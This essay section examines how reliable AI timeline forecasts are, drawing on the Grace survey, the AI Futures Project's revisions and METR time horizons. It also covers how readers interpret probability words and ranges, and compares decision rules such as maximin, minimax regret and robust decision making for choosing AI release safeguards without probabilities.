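*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the largest survey of AI researchers and is the source of the 2047 and 2116 dates given near the start. The survey is now mainly of historical interest. It took place in October 2023, although the full paper came out in a journal only in October 2025. The 2,778 respondents had recently published at leading AI venues. The 2047 date was for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. That date was 2060 in a smaller survey a year earlier, and it had moved by only one year in the six years before that.

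Other respondents, asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, gave a date of 2116, down from 2164. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so this date should be close to the one for tasks, but it is 69 years later. Grace and colleagues don't know why. These respondents had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon, and that may have made full automation seem harder.

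An even simpler change in wording had a large effect. Half the respondents gave the years by which they thought the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance for fixed years. The 50% date for machines that outperform people at every task was 17 years away in the first group and 34 in the second. The first group as a whole therefore put the chance of such machines within 25 years above 50%, and the second put it below. The researchers assigned people to the groups at random, so the wording must have caused most of the difference. Many respondents probably had no settled date in mind before the survey.

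The method of combining answers also affects the forecast. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, so 2047 is the year when the average reaches 50%. Suppose half the researchers were sure the machines would arrive in the 2030s and half were sure of the 2090s. The average would reach 50% around 2040 and stay there for 50 years, so a few people changing sides could move the date by half a century.

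The shift toward earlier dates is more believable than the dates themselves. Even the group with the later answers, 34 years, expected the machines sooner than the combined 2022 survey result of 37 years. But different question wording could have moved the 2047 date by more than a decade, so it is not a reliable measure of what AI researchers believe.

LEAP's newer figures also need careful reading. Murphy and colleagues found that about half the variation in expert forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median date, assuming that happens, was 2050. Those answers imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050, and the overall chance would reach 50% sometime between 2050 and 2065.

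### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

Few forecasters have published as many dated revisions as Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project. The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists their median dates for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last two rows of the table come from later updates.

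| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Lifland: corrections to their model, and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Progress slower than in "AI 2027"; early results from a new model |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | |
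| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Faster growth in METR's time horizons |
| November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028, depending on the author | Same | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

Newspapers made the first revisions look larger than they were. When it came out, "AI 2027" gave 2027 as the most likely single year for AGI, but Kokotajlo's median was already 2028. Several articles compared the old most likely year with the new median and reported the whole difference as a delay.

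*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that its new model's dates for full automation of coding were about three to five years later than the old model's, more because of improvements in the modeling than new evidence. The old model's ranges therefore can't have allowed enough for the chance that the model itself was wrong. Lifland had partly allowed for this by choosing a later date than the old model gave. For the new model, he gave an 80% range of mid-2027 to 2085 for full automation of coding.

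By April 2026, the forecasts were moving back toward earlier dates. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that time horizons were doubling every four to four and a half months, instead of every five and a half. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he cut his estimate of the 80% time horizon needed to automate coding from three years of work to one. He didn't base that change on any measurement of what automating coding requires.

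In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that quantitative measures were advancing at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75%. The estimate depended on the scoring method. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories already gave 75% in February. Progress on time horizons was at 66% of the pace shown on their original graph, but that graph contained an error, and progress was at 104% of the pace on a corrected version.

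The biggest revision came on November 10, 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. In August, even Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. Lifland and colleagues read METR's assessment as showing that AI had made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance that a speedup that large would happen by November.

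The forecast used several methods, which gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Several of them start from METR's estimate or from other evidence about Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The forecast also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. If companies or governments slow development and 2027 passes without the predicted system, nobody can count the forecast as a miss.

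### From 2028 to 2049 with one assumption

The project's model has 33 parameters. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) warns that one of them, the assumption about how doubling times will change, could alone move the date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

A rough calculation shows how much the forecast date for automated coding depends on whether doubling times change. The 80% horizon was 1.5 hours in April 2026. If automating coding takes a horizon of one working year, or about 2,000 hours, that is a little over ten doublings away. Assuming the first doubling takes four months, the horizon reaches 2,000 hours in October 2029 if the rest take just as long, in July 2028 if each takes 10% less time than the last, and in September 2035 if each takes 20% more.

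Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that each doubling of the time horizon should take less time than the last. If AI systems will one day outperform people at tasks of any length, the horizon must eventually become infinite, which steady doubling never achieves. This argument suggests that the curve will bend upward at some point, but it doesn't show when. METR's researcher thinks time horizon is too poorly defined to settle the question. By August, the project preferred other methods, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) relied most on how much AI speeds up programmers.

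METR's simpler model has eight parameters and doesn't use time horizons. Its median date for automating 99% of AI research is 2032. Its inputs are educated guesses, and it probably can't be tested on past data, because AI did very little AI research before 2025. The AI Futures model has the same problem. Both models can show what follows from a set of assumptions, but neither has a record of predicting automation.

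### Cotra's error

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, came third in the 2025 survey. On January 14, 2026, she predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The leading model then had a horizon of about five hours. In February, METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, and in March it corrected a bug and lowered the figure to about 12. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), published on Planned Obsolescence, she wrote that 24 hours was no longer very plausible and that she now expected more than 100.

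She traces the mistake to her choice of trend. Extrapolating from five hours at the 2019 to 2025 doubling time gave about 16 hours by the end of 2026. Using the doubling time since 2024 gave 43 hours, and using the one for 2025 alone gave 54. She had mostly relied on a rule of thumb of two doublings a year, which gave 20 hours, and raised that figure a little. All the data for the faster trends were already available in January, so she could have made a better forecast then.

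Her January range may still prove more accurate than she feared. The newest systems in METR's November results could reportedly finish tasks that take people about a working week. If that means a horizon of around 40 hours, it is at the top of her January range and well below her February guess.

She doesn't always err in the same direction, either. Her review of her 2025 forecasts, also published by Planned Obsolescence, shows that she overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark but underestimated AI revenue, predicting about $17 billion when the outcome was about $30.5 billion. A reader who then lowered all her benchmark forecasts would have made the January forecast worse.

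### Sound updating or ranges that were too narrow

Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will sometimes change a forecast by a lot. If she gives an event a 10% chance, she can expect to raise it to 50% or more up to one time in five. Lifland moved from an early-2030s date for automated coding to a 2027 date for something harder, which is a large change, but one such change could be legitimate.

A better test is whether anyone could have predicted the revision. If a forecaster's dates always move earlier, she should have moved them further the first time. Kokotajlo's moved later for most of 2025 and then earlier, so his past revisions did not make the next one easy to predict. Cotra's error is harder to excuse, because the faster trend was already visible. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi similarly argues that many of the people who revised their forecasts in November were catching up with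 evidence they should have acted on months before.

The 4% figure is the strongest sign that the AI Futures model was overconfident. Two facts weaken this evidence. The figure came from the model, and the forecasters add their own judgment to the model's output. METR also thought the overall speedup could be as low as 1.3, in which case the unlikely event may not have happened. But since the forecasters accepted METR's central estimate and moved their dates a long way because of it, they can't also treat the surprise as unimportant.

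Asking more questions about the same year adds only limited evidence, because one strong new model can affect many of that year's outcomes at once. If the errors on 20 questions have a pairwise correlation of 0.3, their average is only as informative as 20/(1 + 19 × 0.3), or about three, independent questions. Ten years with a few questions each would be a much better test than one year with a hundred. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announced a second round of the survey, which will add one more year.

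### Which numbers come closest to probabilities

Group forecasts of benchmark scores up to a year ahead have earned the most trust. They concern well-defined quantities with published trends, and in 2025 the actual scores fell within the forecast ranges about as often as they should have. A company deciding which security tests it will need next year could reasonably use such an 80% range as it stands, though a single breakthrough could make several ranges wrong at once.

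Forecasts of revenue and danger ratings should have wider ranges than the forecasters gave. In both cases, the median forecasts in the 2025 survey tended to be for too little change, but one year of results isn't enough to show how much to correct them. Forecasts three or more years ahead have a worse record. The 2022 panel badly underestimated AI, even though it included some of the most accurate general forecasters in the world.

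Forecast dates for automated research or AGI are degrees of belief with no track record to support them. They can still be well argued, and the AI Futures Project's are unusually easy to criticize because it publishes its reasons and its mistakes. But even the outcome will be weak evidence about whose forecasts to trust. Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and the project puts it above. If those figures are 40% and 60%, the arrival of such a system in 2027 would favor the project's forecast over Zvi's by only 1.5 to 1.

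## Whether words and ranges inform or mislead their readers

Readers can misunderstand even a forecaster with a good record. In March 1951, American intelligence agencies called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". A few days later, a State Department official asked Sherman Kent, one of the analysts responsible, what odds that meant. Kent put them at about 65%. This startled the official, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. As Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability*, he then asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording what odds they had meant. Their answers ran from 20% to 80%.

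Kent and a colleague drew up a table to fix the meaning of words of likelihood. "Almost certain" meant about 93%, "probable" about 75% and "probably not" about 30%. They reserved "possible", without any adjective, for important events that were neither certain nor impossible and whose odds nobody could estimate. Some colleagues, whom Kent called "poets", objected that the table gave language a false precision. They also thought many readers would miss the intended meaning anyway, which Kent conceded. *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a companion survey by Wark, found general agreement about "probable" and its equivalents but much disagreement about other expressions.

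### A dictionary that readers don't follow

The IPCC has a similar table for its climate reports, in which "likely" means a chance of at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues asked members of the public in 24 countries what probabilities the IPCC's sentences conveyed. One sentence said that heat waves would very likely become more frequent. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, the vast majority took this to mean a chance of around 70%, and only a small minority more than 90%.

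If an event has a 95% chance of happening, misreading that chance as 70% worsens a reader's expected Brier score from about 0.05 to 0.11.

People generally read the IPCC's probability words as closer to 50% than the IPCC intends, so they take "very unlikely" to mean more than the intended maximum of 10%. A developer who calls a danger "very unlikely" may therefore alarm readers more than it means to. Translation can add to the confusion. *Lost in translation?* found that Chinese readers departed further from the IPCC's definitions than British readers did, and varied more among themselves.

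Printing the percentages beside the words helped. For the most extreme words, it doubled the share of readers whose interpretation matched the IPCC's, though they may still have been a minority. Budescu (2016) proposed that the IPCC print percentages beside the words throughout its reports, and that authors with good enough data give a narrower range than the standard one, such as "Likely (65%–75%)".

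### What coarse categories cost

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of Cuban exiles overthrowing Fidel Castro at about 30%. They wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean the odds were good. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) asked whether vague language loses information even when readers know exactly what it means.

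Friedman and colleagues used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015, in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The 380 questions included whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date. They rounded each forecast to the middle of a broader category and calculated how much worse the Brier scores became. With three categories, every forecast above 67% became 83.3%. With two, every forecast became 75% or 25%, which is roughly what a reader learns from "we judge that" or "we judge that not".

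| Forecasters | Seven official phrases | Three categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals without training | 0.6% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Groups with training | 0.9% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| Superforecasters | 1.7% | 54.7% | 141.7% |
| Everyone | 0.9% | 7.3% | 22.1% |

(The figures are median increases in the Brier score, so higher is worse.)

The superforecasters' losses look very large partly because their original errors were so small. If a superforecaster gave an event a 3% chance and it didn't happen, rounding the forecast to 25% would raise the squared error from 0.0009 to 0.0625.

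Most forecasters lose very little accuracy when they use the seven phrases that American intelligence agencies officially recommend instead of numbers. But this assumes that every reader translates each phrase into the right number, and Budescu's results show that most don't. So the main argument against a well-designed set of words is that people misread them.

People who had received an hour of training in probability were better at making fine distinctions between probabilities, and so were people who worked in teams. The ability didn't depend on education or a talent for mathematics. Friedman and colleagues found that the average superforecaster could usefully distinguish about 11 levels of probability.

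Precision didn't always help, though. When Friedman and colleagues rounded forecasts below about 14% to the middle of that range, the superforecasters' median score got 32% worse, but the median for all forecasters improved by 0.5%. Rounding helps when the differences it removes are noise. Suppose a forecaster gives half of a set of events a 2% chance and the other half a 12% chance, but 7% of each half will happen. Changing every forecast to 7% would make them more accurate. Most published estimates of extinction risk fall in this range, and nobody has shown that the people who make them can distinguish a 2% risk from a 12% risk.

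### Ranges, hedges and trust

Officials often avoid mentioning uncertainty because they fear losing the public's trust. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested whether mentioning it reduces trust in five experiments. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text containing a figure, such as the number of unemployed people in Britain. Some saw only the figure (1,484,000). Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), or were told that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

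On a seven-point scale, average trust in the figure was 4.5 without any warning, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the sentence. The small drop for the range could have been due to chance, though it was statistically significant when the researchers pooled four experiments. The range had almost no effect on trust in the people who produced the figure, and the sentence reduced it slightly. In a field experiment with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website, adding a range to the unemployment rate made no measurable difference to trust.

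*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of 10,519 people in 12 countries who read a statistic about COVID-19. Adding a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points, and adding a sentence saying the number was uncertain lowered it by 0.26. In a second study, some British participants read a forecast of the next week's deaths, and adding a range had no measurable effect on trust.

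When van der Bles and colleagues gave readers only the two ends of a range, without a central figure, readers trusted the number less. Many statements about AI also give only the two ends. Adding just the word "estimated" did not reduce trust, but only because readers didn't see the number as any less certain.

Van der Bles and colleagues halved the width of a range for some people and doubled it for others, but this made no significant difference to how uncertain they thought the number was. Participants noticed that there was a range but, without context, did not understand what its width implied. Some readers might therefore see METR's range of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 as no more uncertain than a range of 10 to 14 hours.

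Admitting a specific weakness may work better than giving a general warning. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes an experiment in which students read news articles about cancer research and rated the scientists as more trustworthy when the scientists themselves pointed out limitations of their work. Readers can use a detail like "we tested only 20 people" to judge a result, whereas "it could be higher or lower" is true of almost any estimate.

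### The IPCC's two scales

IPCC authors have a second scale for the strength of the evidence behind a finding. Under the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010), they first describe the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They can then combine the two into a level of confidence, which is not a probability and ranges from "very low" to "very high".

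The rules also limit what authors may state, depending on what they know:

| What the authors know | What they may give |
|---|---|
| The quantity is ambiguous, or they understand the processes poorly or can't measure them | Only the evidence and agreement |
| Whether it will rise or fall, but not by how much | Confidence, if possible |
| Its order of magnitude | Confidence, if possible |
| A range | A likelihood if possible, otherwise confidence |
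| The probability of an event or outcome | A likelihood |
| A full probability distribution | The distribution, or points along it |

In the first three cases, authors give no likelihood at all. In the last two, their confidence should be high or very high. They also must not use "about as likely as not", which means 33% to 66%, to express ignorance. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that authors each write down their judgment before discussing it. Doing this would have exposed the disagreement among Kent's colleagues before they published.

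The system is hard to use well. *Confident, likely, or both?* (2020) notes criticism that IPCC authors applied it inconsistently and that the distinctions between its scales remain unclear. American intelligence agencies have had the same trouble. In a 2017 assessment, the CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin had interfered in the US presidential election to help Donald Trump, while the National Security Agency (NSA) had "moderate confidence". A reader couldn't tell whether the NSA thought this was less likely or just thought the evidence was weaker.

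### The wording of the International AI Safety Report

The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written for governments, is meant to help institutions act on risks "in proportion to their severity and likelihood". But its executive summary and introduction use words such as "likely" and "plausible" without defining a scale for them.

Some statements are clearly about possibility. Bengio and colleagues write that developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests "could not rule out the possibility" that the models could help novices develop biological weapons. In the introduction, they write that the developers were "unable to confidently rule out" the same thing. Neither version gives odds, which is reasonable if nobody knew them. But a reader can't tell whether the testers thought the danger was remote or more likely than not.

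"Plausible" is more ambiguous. Bengio and colleagues call it plausible that by 2030 progress could slow or plateau, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically. If "plausible" means possible, the sentence rules out almost nothing except AI getting worse. The word can't mean "likely" in the IPCC's sense of a chance above 66%, because at most one of the three outcomes could be that probable.

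Even "likely" doesn't always mean the same probability. Bengio and colleagues write that AI "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks", which is a substantial forecast. They also write that safety measures "will likely fail to prevent some AI-related incidents", which is close to certain, because a single failure anywhere would make it true. A careful reader can tell "could not rule out" from "will likely", but can't assign a probability to either.

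Bengio and colleagues could reply that the evidence is often too thin for numbers, and that they included separate forecasts and scenarios to be more specific. The IPCC's rules might well forbid giving a likelihood for the claim about novices, but they would still require a description of the evidence. Bengio and colleagues might write "these models could help novices develop biological weapons (limited evidence, low agreement)". Lohn suggests asking experts how strong the evidence is on each side, and this wording would give governments part of the answer.

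### When a number helps

Friedman and colleagues found that ordinary volunteers could usefully make finer distinctions about world politics than rough words allow, although many analysts had objected to probabilities because they thought the subject was too complex. Subjectivists can fairly expect finer distinctions to be useful in AI forecasts too, where people have shown some skill, such as group forecasts of next year's benchmark scores. Those forecasts should come with numbers, and probably with words beside them.

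Narayanan and Kapoor can point out that the tournament's forecasts were made only 76 days ahead on average, and none were made several years ahead. The experiments therefore don't show that a number makes a forecast of AGI or extinction more accurate. An unsupported "20%" would tell readers more exactly what the forecaster believes, but it might also mislead them. In the trust experiments, people trusted numerical ranges more than verbal warnings, though they couldn't check either. They would probably also trust a made-up range more than a verbal warning.

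Kent and the IPCC both left room for statements without odds, which gives possibilists some support. But "possible" on its own works only if readers know that it implies no particular odds. In Kent's time, interpreters of reconnaissance photographs used "possible" for what he would have called "probable". None of these experiments tested how readers understand "could not rule out", so the phrase may be as ambiguous as "a serious possibility" was in 1951.

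But it would be a mistake to wait for proof of skill before asking for numbers. Nobody could have measured the volunteers' skill if they had answered in words, and Kent's colleagues needed numbers to discover that they disagreed, whether or not any of them was good at forecasting. People who write AI reports could privately record probabilities for questions that will resolve within a year or two, and publish the scores later. Until then, they could publish numbers for the kinds of question on which forecasters have a record. For the rest, they could describe the evidence and say that they can't give odds.

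## How to choose between policies without probabilities

A government that receives a description of the evidence but no probabilities still has to choose a policy. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for making that choice, and an invented example is enough to compare them.

A company has a new model that may or may not be able to help people carry out serious attacks. It can release the model with ordinary safeguards, release it with strict ones, or delay the release for a year. Strict safeguards would stop most of the harm but would also block harmless requests. The table puts all the harms and other drawbacks on one scale.

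| Policy | Loss if the capability is absent | Loss if it is present | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safeguards | 0 | 100 | 90 |
| Strict safeguards | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| Delay | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If the company knew the probability p that the capability is present, it could choose the policy with the lowest expected loss. The expected loss is 100p for ordinary safeguards, 5 + 10p for strict ones and 10 for delay. Ordinary safeguards are best when p is below 5/90, or about 0.056. Strict safeguards are best when p is between 0.056 and 0.5, and delay is best when p is above 0.5.

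### Worst cases and regrets

Without a value for p, the company could choose the policy whose worst possible loss is smallest. The worst losses are 100, 15 and 10, so the company would choose delay. In 1950, the statistician Abraham Wald thought this rule was generally reasonable when nobody knows the probabilities. Economists call it maximin because it maximizes the minimum benefit.

Another rule is to choose the policy whose greatest possible regret is smallest. *Minimax regret with imperfect ex-post knowledge of the state* (Bonanno, 2021) traces this rule to Savage. A policy's regret is how much worse it turns out than the best policy for the actual facts. If the capability is present, the best policy is delay, which loses 10, so ordinary safeguards have a regret of 90 and strict safeguards a regret of 5. If the capability is absent, ordinary safeguards are best, so strict safeguards have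 a regret of 5 and delay a regret of 10. Strict safeguards are the best choice under this rule because their regret is never more than 5.

The economist Charles Manski recommends this rule for public policy. In *Credible Planning under Uncertainty* (Manski, 2024), he argues that a policy with a small maximum regret does nearly as well as the best one, whatever the truth turns out to be.

Subjectivists can answer, as they did about the directors, that a company choosing strict safeguards acts as if p were between 0.056 and 0.5. Wald's theorems support this answer, since in many settings every choice that no alternative clearly beats is the best choice for some set of probabilities. But Manski points out that these theorems don't determine which probabilities to believe.

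### Choosing with a range

Suppose the company's experts can say only that p is between 0.02 and 0.4. The expected loss is then between 2 and 40 for ordinary safeguards, between 5.2 and 9 for strict ones, and 10 for delay. Under a rule from Isaac Levi, a policy is permissible if it is best for at least one probability in the range. This rules out delay but permits both kinds of safeguard. If the company wants a single answer, it can compare the worst expected losses (40, 9 and 10) and choose the policy with the smallest, which is strict safeguards.

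Suppose new tests raise the lower end of the range to 0.1. Strict safeguards are best at every probability from 0.1 to 0.4, so the company doesn't need an exact figure. Settling whether p is 0.15 or 0.35 would not change its decision, although the much smaller difference between 0.04 and 0.07 would. Before asking for a more precise forecast, a company or government should work out the probability at which its decision would change, and then ask whether the evidence puts p above or below that threshold.

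The threshold depends on the losses, which may be just as uncertain as p. If the loss from an attack under ordinary safeguards is 1,000 instead of 100, strict safeguards are the better choice when p exceeds about 0.005. A company that underestimates the harm tenfold could therefore choose the wrong safeguards even if its estimate of p is right.

Levi's rule can also let a company do whatever it already wanted to do. With the wider range, a company in a hurry could choose ordinary safeguards and truthfully say that the rule allowed it. Troffaes (2007) notes in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* that rules of this kind permit fewer options as the range narrows. Comparing worst expected losses, by contrast, usually gives one answer even when people know nothing.

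That single answer can be odd. In *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues give an example with two states. One bet pays 1 in the first state and nothing in the second, another does the reverse, and a third option pays 0.4 in either state. If the first state's probability could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75, the rule picks the sure 0.4, even though at every probability in that range at least one of the bets has a higher expected payment. Tossing a fair coin to choose between the bets would give an expected payment of 0.5 in either state.

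Ranges cause further trouble when decisions come one after another. The philosopher Adam Elga imagines two bets on a coin you know nothing about. The first loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and the second does the opposite. You could reasonably refuse either bet on its own. But together they pay $5 whatever happens, so refusing both gives up a certain gain. Elga concluded that beliefs shouldn't be ranges. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, other philosophers found a rule for ranges that forbids refusing both bets, and Elga acknowledged this in a correction. However, the rule gives strange advice in other cases. A regulator can avoid the problem more simply by considering related decisions together. If it judges twenty small relaxations of a safety rule one at a time, it may permit every one and end up with a policy it would have rejected as a whole.

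### Precaution and remote dangers

The precautionary principle, which appears in many environmental and health policies, resembles the worst-case rule. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* describes it roughly as advice to prioritize avoiding a possible catastrophe, at least in some circumstances, even if that means giving up substantial benefits. One motive for it, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, is that regulators have too often treated uncertainty as a reason to do nothing. Another is moral concern for health, the environment and future generations.

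Taken literally, the worst-case rule bases the whole decision on the worst outcome, however unlikely it is. If p were one in a million, ordinary safeguards would have an expected loss of 0.0001, but a company following the rule would still choose a delay, with a loss of 10. It would make the same choice if p were one half, because the rule ignores probabilities.

Defenders of precaution usually reply that a danger must be a realistic possibility before it counts. Manski similarly wants planners to consider only a credible list of possible states, based on plausible theory and data. The choice among the standards of possibility described earlier strongly affects which dangers count. Under the loosest standard, the list for almost every new technology includes a catastrophe. Katzav's standard, which requires a realistic mechanism, gives a much shorter list, though the danger from a model that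 has completed several steps of an attack in tests would probably still be on it.

This reply helps, but it may bring back the need for probabilities. Most defenders also accept some trade-offs between catastrophic risks and ordinary benefits, because otherwise no benefit could justify even the slightest increase in risk. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* argues that they seem to need either a threshold below which a catastrophic risk doesn't count, or a difference in risk small enough to overlook. Both require some idea of how likely the catastrophe is. Still, it is easier to judge that a danger is well above one in a million than to choose between 3% and 8%, so you need much less evidence to apply a low threshold than to make a forecast.

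Precaution can also be a reason against delay. During the company's year of delay, a less careful competitor might release a similar model, and hospitals might suffer attacks that the company's model could have helped them prevent. If delay could lose 40 as a result, and strict safeguards would still lose at most 15, the worst-case rule now favors strict safeguards over delay. The result depends on which disasters people consider, and those who want a delay will tend to think of different disasters from those who want a release.

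The worst-case rule can also make evidence useless. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems*, prove that in a large class of policy problems, ignoring all the data satisfies the rule. The same thing happens in the example. Suppose a test detects the capability 96% of the time when it is present and gives a false alarm 5% of the time when it is absent. If the company delays after an alarm and uses strict safeguards after a clean result, its expected loss is 5.25 if the capability is absent and 10.2 if it is present. The rule instead selects delaying whatever the result, because the loss is then never more than 10. That lowers the expected loss by 0.2 if the capability is present but raises it by 4.75 if it is absent.

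Minimizing regret does use the test. If the company delays after an alarm and uses ordinary safeguards after a clean result, its greatest regret is 3.6, compared with 5 for strict safeguards without a test. But Montiel Olea and colleagues also find that when data leave enough unknown, infinitely many plans minimize the greatest regret, and all of them sometimes choose the policy at random, which a minister would find hard to defend in public.

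### Regret and the list of options

The usual objection to minimizing regret is that adding an option nobody chooses can change the decision. Suppose the company could also withhold the model and pay for emergency repairs to the software it might attack. The net loss would be 30 if the capability is absent, but only 2 if it is present, because the repairs would also protect against other companies' models.

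The best result when the capability is present is now 2 instead of 10. This raises the regret of strict safeguards in that case from 5 to 13, while the greatest regret of delay stays at 10. The company doesn't choose repairs, because their greatest regret is 30, but adding them to the list changes its choice from strict safeguards to delay.

The statistician Herman Chernoff considered this a very serious fault in 1954, and the economist Ken Binmore told a conference in 2009 that it was "Death to minimax regret". The economist Amartya Sen thought that whether it matters depends on context. Manski replies that consistency across different lists has no value in itself, and that planners should care about choosing well from the options they actually have. When only one policy minimizes the greatest regret, no other policy on the list does at least as well in every state and better in some.

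Manski's reply works for a planner whose options are fixed. But governments often receive their options from officials, companies and campaigners, who could add an impractical proposal just to change the result. A government that uses the rule should therefore check whether its choice stays the same without the options it would never adopt.

Minimizing regret as a feeling leads to even stranger choices. Bonanno considers people who learn only the result of their own choice and assumes that they feel regret only if they know that another choice would have been better. The loss from delay is 10 whether or not the capability is present, so a company that learned only this result would not know whether the delay was necessary. It would feel no regret, so under this version of the rule it would choose delay over strict safeguards. An official who mainly wants to avoid blame might reason the same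 way. Manski's version counts the loss from not making the best choice, whether or not anyone finds out about it.

Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, also uses regret to argue for dividing people between policies. If doctors don't know which of two treatments is better for a group of similar patients, under this rule they give each treatment to some of the group, which avoids giving everyone the worse one. If the company's only options were ordinary safeguards and delay, it would minimize its greatest regret by releasing the model to 10% of its customers. But this assumes that a tenth of the customers would do a tenth of the harm, and a single attacker among them might do all of it. Dividing people works better for trying out a safeguard that annoys users than for releasing a dangerous capability.

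### Planning for many futures

The example has one unknown and three policies, but real plans depend on many unknowns, and people may disagree about how those unknowns affect the outcome. Researchers at RAND developed robust decision making for these cases. It starts with a plan and looks for conditions that would make the plan fail.

*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes the process. Planners first agree on their goals, options and main uncertainties. Analysts then run a computer model hundreds or thousands of times with different assumptions and record how the plan performs. They search the results for combinations of conditions that separate success from failure. The planners revise the plan in response, and the analysts test it again. Eventually the planners decide how much extra cost or difficulty they will accept for a plan that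 works in more futures.

In 2005, a water agency in Southern California wrote a 25-year plan that relied on using 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water. The agency hadn't considered climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 possible futures, and in about 120 of them its cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% higher than the agency's best estimate. High costs came from a combination of three conditions: at least 10% less rain and snow, at least 3% less of it soaking into the ground, and an unexpectedly large effect of climate change on imported water. If any of the three was missing, the plan usually did well.

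The agency could prepare for that combination without deciding how likely it was. RAND modeled an adaptive version of the plan, in which the agency would start with the same projects, check the gap between supply and demand every five years, and act if the gap passed a set limit. This alone reduced the number of expensive futures to about 30. The agency chose an adaptive plan that added some early work on recycling and storage, which reduced the number to 25. These results come from the model, so they don't show that the plan saved customers money. But they helped the agency win support from customers who doubted climate change, because nobody had to accept a climate forecast to see where the old plan was weak.

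Sometimes the method finds a threshold. In 2007, when Congress was deciding whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance, two government agencies had estimated that renewal would cost taxpayers money, assuming that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. RAND varied 17 assumptions and found that whether renewal saved money depended mainly on two of them, the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion of losses and the amount Congress would pay the uninsured. Renewal saved money at almost any level of payment above zero, so Congress could base its decision on whether it expected to pay uninsured owners, without settling the exact chance of an attack.

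### Probabilities hidden in the futures

Counting futures doesn't necessarily avoid the need for probabilities. As with versions of a climate model, the count depends on which futures the analysts include, so 120 expensive futures out of 200 don't mean that the water plan had a 60% chance of failing. If someone tested the AI company's policies in 100 futures and averaged the losses, they would in effect choose p when they chose the futures. Ordinary safeguards would have the lower average loss if the capability were present in 4 of the futures, and strict safeguards would if it were present in 10.

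In 1951, the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed averaging each option's best and worst results, with a weight that reflects how pessimistic the planner is. In the example, a weight of 5% on the worst result favors ordinary safeguards and a weight of 10% favors strict ones. The threshold is again about 5.6%, so this weight, too, works exactly as a probability would.

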